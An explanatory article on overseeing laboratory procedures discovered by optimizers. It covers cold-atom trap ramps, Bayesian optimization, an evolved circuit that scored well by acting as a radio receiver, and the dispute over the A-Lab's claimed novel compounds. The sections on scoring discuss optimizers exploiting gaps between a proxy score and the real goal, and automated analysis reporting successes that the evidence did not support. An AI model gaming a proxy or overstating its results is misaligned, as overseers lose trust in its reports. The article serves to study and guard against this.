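# Overseeing machine-discovered laboratory procedures that humans cannot explain

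## How an optimizer finds a laboratory procedure nobody can explain

A self-driving laboratory runs experiments by itself. Software chooses the settings, machines run the experiment, and the measured result guides the next choice. The software is often a black-box optimizer, which improves the result by trying settings and measuring the outcome, without a model of the underlying physics or chemistry. The settings and timings it returns as best are called a discovered procedure. Some discovered procedures beat the baseline procedure, the best one people had designed for the same task on the same apparatus, and occasionally the people who built the apparatus cannot explain why. Whoever runs or judges the laboratory must then decide how far to rely on the procedure without an explanation.

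Some of the clearest cases come from cold-atom physics. Many of its experiments take only seconds or minutes to repeat, computers already control most of the apparatus, and one measurement of the atoms is enough to compute a score.

### Jagged ramps in a magneto-optical trap

A magneto-optical trap uses laser light and a magnetic field to collect atoms from a thin gas and hold them in a vacuum chamber. The lasers run slightly below the frequency that the atoms absorb best. An atom moving toward a laser meets the light at a slightly higher frequency, just as an approaching siren sounds higher. It therefore absorbs more of the oncoming light, which slows it down. The magnetic field grows stronger away from the center and shifts the atoms' absorption frequency, so an atom that strays absorbs more light from the beam that pushes it back.

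Tranter, Slatyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multiparameter optimisation of a magneto-optical trap using deep learning*, worked with a trap that held about ten billion rubidium atoms in a cloud five centimeters long, at about 100 millionths of a degree above absolute zero. They used the cloud for quantum memory, the storage of a light pulse's quantum state in atoms, and for that purpose the quantity to raise is the optical depth. Optical depth, or OD, measures how strongly the cloud absorbs light. Light tuned exactly to the atoms' absorption frequency comes out weakened by a factor of $e^{-OD}$, so an optical depth of 1 lets 37% of it through and an optical depth of 5 less than 1%. In the hundreds, nothing measurable gets through, and experimenters tune the probe light off to one side, where the transmitted fraction is

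$$\frac{I_t}{I_0} = \exp\left(-OD\,\frac{\gamma^2/4}{\Delta^2+\gamma^2/4}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is how far the probe's frequency is from the absorption frequency, and $\gamma$ is the decay rate of the excited atoms, which sets the width of the absorption line.

A compression stage of about 20 milliseconds squeezes the cloud shortly before the measurement. During this stage, the baseline procedure steadily raised the magnetic field. It also shifted the frequency of a second laser, the repump, which returns atoms to the cooling cycle after they have dropped into a state that the trapping light does not affect. Less repumping leaves more atoms in that state, where the pressure of the light no longer drives them apart. These changes were smooth and ran in one direction, in line with physical intuition about gentle compression.

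The group divided the stage into 21 steps of one millisecond. In each step, the optimizer could set the frequency of the trapping light, the frequency of the repump light and the strength of the magnetic field. These three controls gave it 63 independent numbers to choose, and the settings could change freely from one step to the next. Because the trap had to refill after each trial, the optimizer could test only about one set of numbers every ten seconds. The search began with 126 training runs and converged after about 520 more, taking roughly two hours in all.

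The human ramps gave an optical depth of 535 ± 8 and the machine's ramps 970 ± 20, an increase of 81%. The comparison looks fair. Tranter and colleagues described the human figure as the best their system could reach with current methods, and it matched what they had reported earlier for quantum memory. For the final figures, they also scanned the probe across a wide range of frequencies and fitted the absorption curve, rather than relying on the quick transmission reading that had guided the search.

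The winning ramps look nothing like the baseline. They jump from one edge of the allowed range to the other, millisecond by millisecond, and "show little regard for continuity or monotonicity". Each of the software's three neural networks settled on its own set of numbers. Searches on other days found many more solutions with slightly different profiles and scores within a few percent of the best. Whenever the group adjusted the controls by hand around any of these solutions, the optical depth fell. The ranking of the solutions stayed the same despite the apparatus's daily drift.

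The group wrote that the shapes "hint at dynamics that are not well understood". They speculated that the cause might be linked to an effect seen in optical lattices (grids of light that hold atoms), in which atoms are released and caught again, but they did not test the idea in that paper.

### The closed loop, step by step

The search itself is not mysterious, and an earlier experiment at the Australian National University shows the loop in its simplest complete form. *Fast machine-learning online optimization of ultra-cold-atom experiments* (Wigley, Everitt and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment, which aimed to make a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that large numbers of its atoms share one quantum state. The last step toward a condensate is evaporative cooling. Two crossed laser beams hold the atoms, and as the experimenter lowers the power of the beams, the most energetic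 atoms escape and the rest collide and settle at a lower temperature. Experimenters usually lower the power exponentially, which in theory is nearly optimal under simplifying assumptions that many real experiments probably break.

**Parameters.** The loop takes the procedure as a list of numbers, $X = (x_1, \dots, x_M)$. Wigley and colleagues controlled three ramps. They described each ramp by its start value, its end value and three coefficients that bend the straight line between those values. They also included one duration shared by all three ramps, for a total of 16 parameters.

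**Run.** The control system turns the list into ramps and cools the atoms. It then switches off the trap, lets the cloud expand for 30 milliseconds and photographs its shadow.

A cost function turns the photograph into a single number that the optimizer tries to minimize. A handful of runs near condensation does not accurately determine temperature and atom number, the natural ingredients for this number, so the group instead averaged the optical depth over the part of the image between two thresholds, one just above the noise and one just below the point where the image saturates. A warm cloud scores high because its edges are broad and blurred, while a condensate has sharp edges and scores low. The apparatus ran each list twice, and the spread between the two runs gave an estimate of uncertainty. If no atoms appeared in either run, the software entered a fixed high cost.

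**Surrogate.** With some runs in hand, the software fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the score of settings not yet tried. Wigley and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which gives two numbers for any untried list: a predicted cost and an uncertainty. It rests on the assumption that similar settings give similar costs, and a correlation formula says how similar:

$$K(X, X') = \exp\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{(x_j - x'_j)^2}{h_j^2}\right).$$

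Each parameter $j$ has its own correlation length $h_j$, which is roughly how far that parameter must move before the cost changes noticeably. If two lists differ in one parameter only, by one correlation length, their costs have a correlation of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. At two correlation lengths the figure is $e^{-4}$, about 0.02, and a run at one setting carries almost no information about the other. A short length therefore marks a sensitive parameter and a long one marks a parameter that hardly matters. Nobody supplies the lengths in advance. The software searches for the values that make the observed costs most probable. The predicted cost is then

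$$\mu(X) = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_i\, K(X, X_i),$$

an overall level $\beta$ plus a contribution from each of the $N$ past runs, which fades with distance from that run. The weights $\gamma_i$ come from fitting the costs already measured. The uncertainty shrinks close to past runs and grows in regions where there are none.

**Choice.** The software could now test the settings with the lowest predicted cost, but it might then circle forever around a mediocre solution. It could test the settings about which the model is least certain, and spend its runs mapping territory of no use. Wigley and colleagues alternated between the two by minimizing

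$$B(X) = b\,M(X) - (1-b)\,\Sigma(X),$$

where $M$ is the predicted cost and $\Sigma$ its uncertainty. At $b = 0$ only uncertainty counts, so the search explores. At $b = 1$ only the predicted cost counts, so the search exploits what it has. The software raised $b$ from 0 to 1 in steps and then started again, with a bound on how far each trial could move from the best settings so far. Minimizing $B$ takes hundreds of imaginary experiments on the surrogate, which cost only computing time. The winner goes to the apparatus, its real cost joins the data, and the loop starts over.

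Trying ten values of each of the 16 parameters in every combination would take $10^{16}$ runs. A simplex search, an older method that moves a small cluster of trial points downhill without a surrogate, reached a condensate in 145 runs. The Gaussian-process loop began from 20 training runs shared with the simplex search and needed about 10 more. With the training runs included, its advantage is closer to five times than ten, which still saves a lot of laboratory time.

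The same experiment also shows that an optimizer can succeed without its users understanding why. In the 16-parameter search, the software quickly found good correlation lengths for the end points of the three ramps, the parameters that mattered most. The other lengths had not settled even after the condensate appeared, so the surrogate model could guide the search but could not show the group which of the remaining parameters were unimportant. To get an interpretable model, the group ran a smaller problem with seven parameters, one of which was connected to nothing, and had the software compare 16 candidate sets of correlation lengths. This search was slower, but the fitted model's predictions did not vary with the unconnected parameter. Once the group removed that parameter, the search converged faster and ended with a better condensate.

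Even a well-fitted surrogate gives only a limited explanation, because it relates settings to scores and does not represent atoms, collisions or temperatures. It can show an operator that the result depends strongly on the end of one ramp and hardly at all on the start of another, but not why.

Bayesian optimization is the general name for this kind of search, in which a probabilistic surrogate picks the next trial. Most later versions change one of two parts. A common replacement for the sweeping rule is expected improvement, which Anton, Henderson and colleagues (2023) set out in *Review and experimental benchmarking of machine learning algorithms for efficient optimization*:

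$$EI(X) = \mathrm{E}\left[\max(0,\; y_{\min} - y(X))\right].$$

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a trial at $X$ would beat the lowest cost so far, $y_{\min}$, counting any trial that doesn't beat it as zero. A setting scores well either because its predicted cost is low or because the prediction is so uncertain that a large gain is possible, so one formula covers both exploiting and exploring. When readings are noisy, a single lucky one can make $y_{\min}$ too low, and the search may then waste trials around a poor local minimum. Anton and colleagues tested a variant that averages the formula over many possible sets of true costs compatible with the noisy readings.

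The surrogate also changes. The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, and for 63 parameters and several hundred runs, Tranter and colleagues judged that the fitting would soon take longer than the experiment. A neural network's fitting time grows only in proportion to the number of runs, so they trained three networks on the same data from different random starting points and tested the settings that each predicted to be best. The disagreement among the networks served as an uncertainty estimate. Every fourth trial came from a separate evolutionary search, so that the training data kept including settings that did not come from the networks' predictions.

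### From research result to routine maintenance

The method used in both experiments is now routine in laboratories. It spread largely through M-LOOP, the open-source package that grew out of the condensate work and in which Tranter and colleagues built their neural networks. At Oxford, Barker, Style and colleagues (2020), in *Applying machine learning optimization methods to the production of a quantum gas*, used M-LOOP on an apparatus that people had tuned by hand over many years. The hand-tuned condensate held 110,000 atoms. A Gaussian-process search over the evaporation stages raised that to 380,000, and a search over the sensitive settings of all the cooling stages together reached 450,000. Since such a search could finish within an hour, the team proposed repeating it every week, or every day if necessary, to correct for slow drift.

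In 2023, Anton and colleagues called Bayesian optimization with Gaussian processes the most popular machine-learning technique in the field. They explained that the theory of laser and evaporative cooling is well understood, but each apparatus is unique, so its best settings have to be found by experiment. The review *Machine learning applications in cold atom quantum simulators* by Schlömer and Bohrdt (2025) describes the method as widely used and cites searches over as many as 55 parameters, including one that found a procedure for producing a condensate in 575 milliseconds.

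Recent papers increasingly mention the optimizer only in passing. *A low-cost modular FPGA-based control system for neutral atom tweezer arrays* (Ye, Jorapur and colleagues, 2026) describes electronics built at Argonne National Laboratory to run an experiment on single ytterbium atoms, and it covers the optimizer in three sentences. A Gaussian-process program sets the stage durations, light intensities, laser frequencies and trim fields, and the group reruns the optimization regularly to keep the sequences robust. The weekly tune-up that Barker and colleagues proposed has become routine, at least in this laboratory.

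Bayesian optimization slows down or fails to converge as the number of parameters grows, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. Geng, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient production of sodium Bose-Einstein condensates in a hybrid trap*, avoided this at the Joint Quantum Institute in Maryland. They started from settings found by hand, measured which parameters were strongly correlated, and optimized the correlated groups one at a time until they had covered every parameter of the production sequence. They produced a condensate of 4.2 million atoms after 12 seconds of evaporation, and one of 920,000 atoms when they cut the evaporation to 7 seconds. People made several of the decisions in that search, including the starting point and the grouping, and different decisions might have led to a different procedure.

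Language-model agents, AI systems built on large language models that plan and issue laboratory actions through software tools, have also begun to make these choices. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Copilot for Quantum Sensor*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2025) in China had such agents select an optimization method, look up the hardware's permitted ranges and run Bayesian optimization on a rubidium apparatus. Within a few hours and without human intervention, the system cooled 100 million atoms to less than one millionth of a degree above absolute zero, about a hundred times faster than manual work. The trap settings were mostly easy to explain. The good values for light intensity and magnetic-field gradient were close to the hardware's upper limits, as standard theory predicts, because stronger light slows the atoms more and a steeper field holds them more tightly.

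Many discovered procedures are unsurprising in this way. *Optimizing loading of cold cesium atoms into a hollow-core fiber* (Anderson, Venuturumilli and colleagues, 2025) compared a two-parameter search with a manual scan of the same grid, and both found the same optimum. Such a scan is a good check on the software, but it becomes impossible long before 16 parameters, let alone 63.

Optimizers do still find ramps with strange shapes. At Fudan University in Shanghai, Min, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preparation of Fermionic Superfluids in an Optical Dipole Trap*, used a reinforcement-learning program to tune 20 parameters of an evaporation ramp for lithium atoms. Such a program uses a reward to learn which changes to make next. This one changed the ramp only between runs, so it produced a fixed sequence rather than a policy that changes settings during a run. Its ramp beat the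 usual exponential curve by 19% when the ramp lasted two seconds, and by 130% when it lasted half a second. The half-second ramp starts by falling more slowly than an exponential, then drops steeply with a series of flat plateaus, and spends more than half of its time removing the last 2% of the power. Min and colleagues expect the plateaus to give the atoms time to share out their energy, and they connect the long tail with the gas responding more slowly as it nears the superfluid transition. Both ideas are plausible, but they reported no run without the plateaus.

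Crump, Sadeghi and Hoogerland (2026) write in *Machine-Learning Optimization and Characterization of a High-Optical-Depth Two-Color Nanofiber Trap* that whether machine-learning searches yield insight into the parameters, as well as better performance, "remains largely unexplored". In their own experiment in Auckland, they tuned up to 17 parameters at a time, in sessions of 200 to 500 measurements. This raised the optical depth from below 0.5 to 15.1 for cesium atoms held beside a glass fiber thinner than the wavelength of the light it carries. When they went back through the data, they found that the magnetic fields accounted for most of the improvement. The fields that position the cloud before the main coil switches off seemed to depend on the fields that compensate for the switching, and such a pair is hard to tune by hand because neither can be improved alone.

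### Three meanings of "cannot explain"

When people cannot explain a discovered procedure, its mechanism may be unknown to science, or it may be a familiar mechanism that nobody has recognized in this form. The puzzling details may also be accidents of the search, with no mechanism behind them. The procedure looks the same on the screen in each case, but the sensible oversight differs.

An unknown mechanism is the most exciting possibility and the hardest to establish. Tranter and colleagues, Barker and colleagues, and Min and colleagues all reported optima that they had not expected, but none of them demonstrated new physics. Even the guess about the rubidium trap involves an effect already seen in another kind of apparatus. If a mechanism really is unknown, researchers cannot use theory to predict where the procedure will stop working or what else it does besides improving the score. Past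 tests are then the only reason to trust the procedure, so it should be approved only for the conditions tested. A change of scale, material or energy requires new tests, and the tests should measure more than the quantity that the optimizer was improving. How much this matters depends on what can go wrong. A bad run in a magneto-optical trap wastes a cloud of atoms and about ten seconds, whereas a chemical reaction that releases heat or gas could injure someone if its mechanism is unknown.

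A familiar mechanism in an unfamiliar form is probably more common, and the Oxford experiment may be a good example. One of its traps uses a rotating magnetic field, which the group had always kept circular because they expected a circle to work best. The optimizer made the field elliptical during parts of the sequence, and the result turned out to be highly sensitive to the ellipse. Barker and colleagues wrote that such features might indicate underlying physics or imperfections in the apparatus, and they leaned toward a mundane explanation. They already knew that the axis of the rotating field did not line up with the axis of another trap in the sequence, and they suggested that the elliptical field damps the sloshing that starts when the atoms move from one trap to the other. Schlömer and Bohrdt describe a similar case with thulium, where optimization exposed a bottleneck that nobody had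 recognized. Collisions among three atoms were throwing them out of the trap, a process called three-body loss. Once the researchers understood this, they adjusted the magnetic field and ended with more atoms.

In cases like these, the missing knowledge already exists in somebody's head or in a textbook, so a specialist should review the procedure and then an experiment should test the specialist's explanation in a way that could prove it wrong. For the ellipse, the obvious experiment is to align the two axes and see whether the advantage disappears. Once the mechanism is correctly identified, everything already known about its limits and hazards applies to the procedure. Identifying it also shows where the procedure is useful. If the ellipse compensates for a crooked coil in Oxford, another laboratory has no reason to copy it, and a technician who straightens the coil may make the condensate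 worse until someone runs the optimizer again.

Accidents of the search arise because a cost function rewards only the score. If a parameter has no effect, nothing moves it toward a simple value, so it stays wherever the last good trial left it. The dummy parameter used by Wigley and colleagues is a clear example. A printout of the best settings would have shown seven equally precise numbers, and a reader could have spent a long time wondering about the physics of the seventh. Demanding an explanation does harm here, since people are good at inventing one. It is more useful to simplify the procedure by returning suspicious settings to their baseline values, smoothing out the jumps, and repeating the search from another starting point to see what survives. If the score holds, the simpler version is better because it has fewer features to reproduce and may put less strain on the equipment.

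One procedure can contain all of these at once, and the rubidium trap may well do so. The small differences among its many near-equal solutions are good candidates for accidents. They can't be varied independently, though, because adjusting any of the solutions by hand always lowered the optical depth. The settings evidently work in combination, and more than one combination works. The large swings are less likely to be accidents, because smooth ramps never came close to the same result. It makes sense to start with the easy step of removing accidents, then show what remains to people who know the physics, and reserve the restrictions that suit an unknown mechanism for whatever they still can't identify.

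## Checking that the score measures the intended result

When people design a procedure, they have a reason to expect it to work, and they can compare the measured result with that expectation. When a machine discovers a procedure that nobody understands, the score is the only evidence that it works, so the procedure is only as trustworthy as the score.

A score always measures something close to the goal, not the goal itself. Suppose that higher scores are better and write the score at settings $X$ as

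$$S(X) = G(X) + E(X),$$

where $G$ is the result people want and $E$ is the measurement error. If the error is random and has nothing to do with the settings, averaging several runs shrinks it. If it depends on the settings, averaging does not help, because the same settings produce the same error every time. The search stops where no small change in any setting $x_j$ raises $S$, which means that

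$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}.$$

Unless the error $E$ is flat at the point the optimizer chose, the real result $G$ could still be better. The optimizer has given up some of $G$ for a larger gain in $E$, and in a bad case nearly all of the apparent improvement is error.

Nobody can tell from reading a procedure whether its score measures the intended result. The jagged ramps of the rubidium trap would look just as strange if they only pushed the probe light away from the detector. The checks therefore have to examine the measurement, and most of them should be done before the search starts.

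### Goal, proxy and the gap between them

The first step is to write two separate sentences. One states the goal in terms of the sample, and the other states the proxy, which is what the instrument records and how the software turns that into a number. For the rubidium trap, the goal was a cloud with a high optical depth, and the proxy was a small amount of light reaching a photodetector during a short pulse. The proxy has to be worded this literally because "strong absorption" would already assume that the atoms had absorbed the missing light.

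The next step is to list the physical ways the proxy could improve without any progress toward the goal. The person who built the detector is usually better at this than the person who wrote the optimizer. In the trap, the laser might dim, or atoms left over from the previous trial might add to the absorption. The cloud might also bend the light, because a dense gas of atoms acts as a lens, and the software counts light deflected past the detector as absorbed.

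After that, close each route in the apparatus. Tranter and colleagues used large focusing optics to eliminate the effects of lensing, because they saw that lensing could allow "gaming" of the cost function. They dealt with the laser's power in the cost function itself,

$$C(X) = \frac{1}{P}\int_{t_i}^{t_f} p(t)\,dt,$$

where $p(t)$ is the detector signal during the pulse and $P$ comes from a reference signal that follows the laser's power. If the laser dims, both fall together. The pause for refilling the trap also kept one trial from flattering or spoiling the next. It is tempting to leave the apparatus alone and add a penalty to the cost function instead, but a penalty needs its own measurement of the unwanted effect, and that measurement can have gaps too.

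Finally, overseers should hold back a second measurement that the optimizer never sees and that fails in different ways from the first. The frequency scan that Tranter and colleagues made afterwards is a good check against lensing if it covers both sides of the absorption frequency. A cloud that focuses light on one side spreads it on the other, so lensing would make the symmetric absorption formula fit badly. The team also photographed the cloud from the side with a separate, expanded beam, so a fault in the probe detector could not have produced the picture. The picture showed more atoms near the axis of the probe beam, a more even spread along the cloud's length, and a halo of atoms around the top.

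The second measurement loses its value if people consult it after every search and keep the procedure that does best on it, because they are then optimizing for it as part of the score.

It also helps to record whether each run was valid separately from its score. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of laboratories run by learned software, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a single reward falls both when the apparatus carries out an experiment wrongly and when the software chooses a poor one, so one cannot tell from the reward alone which to fix. They propose counting actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, and they want independent confirmation before anyone treats a result as a claim.

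### The oscillator that was a radio receiver

No list of loopholes is complete, as an experiment in electronics showed. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design circuits that were physical rather than simulated. Such an algorithm scores a population of candidates and builds the next generation by recombining and altering the better ones. A grid of electronic switches connected ten transistors on a board, and a computer could set the switches to a new circuit in less than a millisecond.

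The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating voltage, running at 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz). Conventional oscillators take their timing from a capacitor, which is hard to build into a chip when the frequency is low. Layzell wanted one without capacitors. A converter turned the frequency of the circuit's output into a voltage, the software took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds, and the algorithm tried to raise the fitness

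$$F = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz},\\[1ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\ \text{Hz}.\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the average strength of the output and $f$ its average frequency. The bracket is largest when $f$ is on target. The ratio of the lowest to the highest reading is higher when the frequency is steadier. It equals 1 for a constant frequency and about 0.92 for one that varies between 24 and 26 kHz. The constant $k$ converts frequency to volts, and the target frequency corresponds to 3 volts.

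Layzell made the frequency term count only above 60 cycles per second to exclude hum from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 and leaks into nearby circuits. He could not exclude every false signal, because the search needed something to build on. Transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, as preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation confirmed. The term $a$ therefore rewards any output, including noise.

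Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the target and outputs of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, showed weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The 20 readings covered only two milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to score well.

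A receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The evolved circuits used the printed board's copper tracks as the aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. The group confirmed the high resistance by testing circuits that didn't oscillate. When someone brought a hand close to one, its output voltage often rose and stayed up until that person touched ground.

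Nobody had counted the tracks or the open switches as components, so a list of loopholes based on the ten transistors would have omitted them. The circuit diagram would not have revealed the receiver either. Bird and Layzell could not fully explain even the genuine oscillators. A simulation that included the expected stray capacitance did not oscillate, and replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. The oscilloscope revealed the receivers because it showed the signal itself instead of the few numbers used to calculate the fitness. A longer sampling time or a metal screen around the board might have excluded them from the start.

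A procedure can come to depend on the second instrument being connected. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. Its probe connected them to ground through ten million ohms, and they depended on that path. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, confirming the explanation. The held-back instrument should therefore stay disconnected during the search, and the final procedure should also pass a test with every unnecessary instrument removed.

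Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They started again without the iron only after the computer reset their switches in the original order. The score was correct in this case, since the circuits did oscillate at the right frequency, but the written goal was incomplete. It should also list the conditions that must not affect the result, such as what else is plugged in.

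### How the A-Lab decided that it had made a compound

In the radio experiment, a glance at an oscilloscope was enough to check the score. A score is harder to check when software produces it by interpreting an ambiguous measurement, as happened at the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots weigh and mix powders, heat them in furnaces and carry the products to an X-ray instrument. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the control software, which had by then been used to process more than 3,500 samples.

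*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, with supporting calculations from Google DeepMind. The targets were labelled "theoretical", meaning that they were not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard catalogue of known structures.

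The search for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate, shows how the laboratory worked at its best. Szymanski and colleagues set it out in the article's supplement:

1. Language models trained on published recipes proposed four mixtures, which the robots heated to 1100 °C. The products were glassy and contained little of the target.
2. At 800 °C, all four mixtures turned into the same two simpler phosphates. According to the database, those two had almost no energy left to gain by combining into the target, only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.
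3. The software chose two more mixtures. One of them formed a different intermediate at 900 °C, with 77 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom still to gain.
4. At 1000 °C, that mixture gave a powder that the software read as 75% target. The rule was to stop above 50%, so the search ended.

Everything in this loop depends on reading the powder correctly. In a crystal, the atoms repeat in layers, and X-rays of wavelength $\lambda$ reflect strongly only at angles $\theta$ that satisfy $\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$, where $d$ is the spacing between layers. A powder therefore gives a series of peaks that serves as a fingerprint of the compounds in it. To test a proposed structure, chemists calculate the pattern it would give and adjust details such as the spacing until the calculated curve lies as close as possible to the measured one. This is Rietveld refinement, and a common measure of the remaining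 mismatch is

$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}} - y_i^{\text{calc}})^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}})^2}},$$

which compares the measured and calculated intensities at every angle $i$, with weights $w_i$ that reflect the precision of each reading.

At the A-Lab, a neural network proposed which compounds were present, and a second program adjusted the fit to find how much of each there was. Szymanski and colleagues trained the second program by reinforcement learning, with a reward for lowering $R_{wp}$ and a penalty for taking too many steps. They trained it on eight patterns from samples of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃. It recovered the known proportions of 56% and 44% reasonably well on three test mixtures of two other compounds.

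The goal was to make the predicted compound, and the proxy was a computer fit that assigned more than half of the powder to it. A low $R_{wp}$ means that the proposed compounds can reproduce the pattern, but other compounds might also reproduce it. The program could change the spacing, the particle size, the strain, the position of the sample and the proportions of the compounds, but none of these describes which kind of atom sits where. The software tried recipes until one passed, and a misreading in the target's favor ended the search just as a real success did, so the software could collect misreadings without searching for them.

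These errors don't show up as equipment faults. Over 2,455 samples, the A-Lab logged problems in about 3.9% of its operations, nearly all of them mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. The system stops the task and alerts a person when a crucible is dropped, but if it misreads a diffraction pattern, it still reports a result as usual.

### The critique of the 41 compounds

Chemists at Princeton and University College London soon objected. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the 41 compounds from the headline and two more that the A-Lab's staff obtained later by regrinding or hotter firing. Only 36 of the 43 counted as full successes. In the other seven samples, the target made up less than half of the powder by weight.

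They found problems with 35 of the 36 full successes, and many compounds had more than one:

- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted so badly, often missing strong peaks altogether, that it was no evidence of anything.
- In eight cases, the structure used in the fit was not the structure that the database had predicted.
- In 24 cases, a disordered version of the compound was already known, and nothing in the data favored the predicted ordered version.
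- In three cases, the identification was right but other people had already reported the compound.

The third problem is the most instructive because a better fit does not necessarily fix it. In an ordered crystal, two metals occupy alternating positions. In a disordered one, they are distributed randomly over the same positions. The difference can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic behavior, so Leeman and colleagues treat the two as different materials. Standard calculations of stability require a definite atom at each position, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures, although real powders are often disordered.

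Ordering usually adds some peaks or makes others stronger, and where it does, an X-ray pattern can decide the matter. For Mg₃NiO₄, a magnesium nickel oxide, the predicted ordered structure should give a peak near 21.1° that the A-Lab's pattern did not contain. Leeman and colleagues then used the size of the repeating unit to work out what the powder was. When two oxides mix freely, the length of the unit's edge changes roughly in proportion to the composition. Pure magnesium oxide has an edge of 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter), pure nickel oxide 4.1718, and the A-Lab's powder 4.2031. The share of nickel is then

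$$\frac{4.2140 - 4.2031}{4.2140 - 4.1718} \approx 0.26,$$

where the recipe called for 0.25. The powder was an ordinary mixture of the two oxides, of a kind that chemists have studied for decades. The robots had made a material with the right composition, but it was neither the predicted structure nor new.

In other cases, the X-ray pattern could not have settled which compound the A-Lab had made. The A-Lab reported an ordered compound of lead, tin and antimony whose calculated pattern is almost identical to that of a disordered compound known since the 1980s. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin has 50 while antimony has 51, so swapping one for the other hardly changes the peaks. Peak positions, which depend on the size of the unit cell, were little help because the predicted sizes were not accurate enough. Szymanski and colleagues had trained a model to correct the computed cell volumes,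 but its average error was still 1.78%, or about 0.6% in the length of an edge. Leeman and colleagues compared five such lead compounds with their known disordered relatives and found that the edges differed by at most 0.5%.

Sometimes the deciding evidence lay outside the measured range. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, a magnesium copper vanadate, the main sign of order would be a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's data started at 10°. Listing the ways the known compound could be mistaken for the target would have revealed this problem before the first run, and extending the scan might have shown whether the peak was there.

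Some powders were probably mixtures of known compounds. The A-Lab counted Ba₂ZrSnO₆ as a success, but Leeman and colleagues found that a mixture of two unreacted starting materials and two known barium compounds fit the X-ray diffraction pattern better. The compound closest in composition to the target made up 21% of the powder, below the laboratory's own 50% threshold for success.

They concluded that the A-Lab had correctly made three of the 58 targets, or 5%, and that none of the three was new. One was the calcium iron phosphate described above, the only identification they considered convincing, and even that compound had recently been found elsewhere. Another, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, was one of the two targets that had needed human help.

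The critique also has limits. Leeman and colleagues had no access to the powders or the original data files, so they traced the patterns from the published figures and refined those. They did not claim that their fits were definitive, and they did not provide alternative refinements for all 43 compounds. They showed that known materials explained much of the evidence at least as well as new ones did, which undermines a claim of discovery but does not prove what every sample contained.

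### The replies and the 2026 correction

According to Leeman and colleagues, the Berkeley group conceded in its first reply that the A-Lab's work fell short of human standards, but maintained that it was a quick way to show that a substance can be made, before human chemists improve the synthesis. The group also said that the materials had been new to the A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues rejected the first argument because the data did not show that the predicted substances had been made, and the second because the A-Lab paper's title and abstract had promised "novel" materials.

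Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues formally responded in 2026 with an *Author Correction*. They had reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. It confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of the 40 reported successes, but the other four were inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. The correction also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which the group had mistakenly included in the training data, so it could not count as new to the software, whatever the powder contained. Leeman and colleagues had objected to the same compound because chemists had described a disordered version of it in 1970.

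Szymanski and colleagues wrote that readers could misinterpret their original claims of novelty. They had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". The article's title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

| Way of counting | Made | Targets | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article, 2023 | 41 | 58 | 71% |
| Original article, with two compounds that needed human help | 43 | 58 | 74% |
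| After removing the compound from the training data | 40 | 57 | 70% |
| After also removing the four inconclusive compounds | 36 | 57 | 63% |
| Leeman and colleagues, correctly made | 3 | 58 | 5% |
| Leeman and colleagues, correctly made and new | 0 | 58 | 0% |

By the group's own count, the success rate fell by about eight percentage points, almost entirely because of the four inconclusive compounds. The much larger gap between 63% and 5% comes mainly from different definitions of success. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the correction counts partially disordered versions of a target as successes. Leeman and colleagues counted only the predicted structure.

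The critics were right about novelty, and the correction withdraws the claim that most readers had taken from the article. The supplement now supports the critics too. For 44 of the 57 targets, it cites an earlier report of the same or a related material. The A-Lab's staff had originally counted 38 of those 44 as made, with or without human help, but only four of the other 13. Compounds with known relatives may be easier to make, so this difference does not show that the software misread them. But Leeman and colleagues disputed the evidence for all four successes that had no earlier report, which leaves little evidence that the A-Lab could make unfamiliar compounds.

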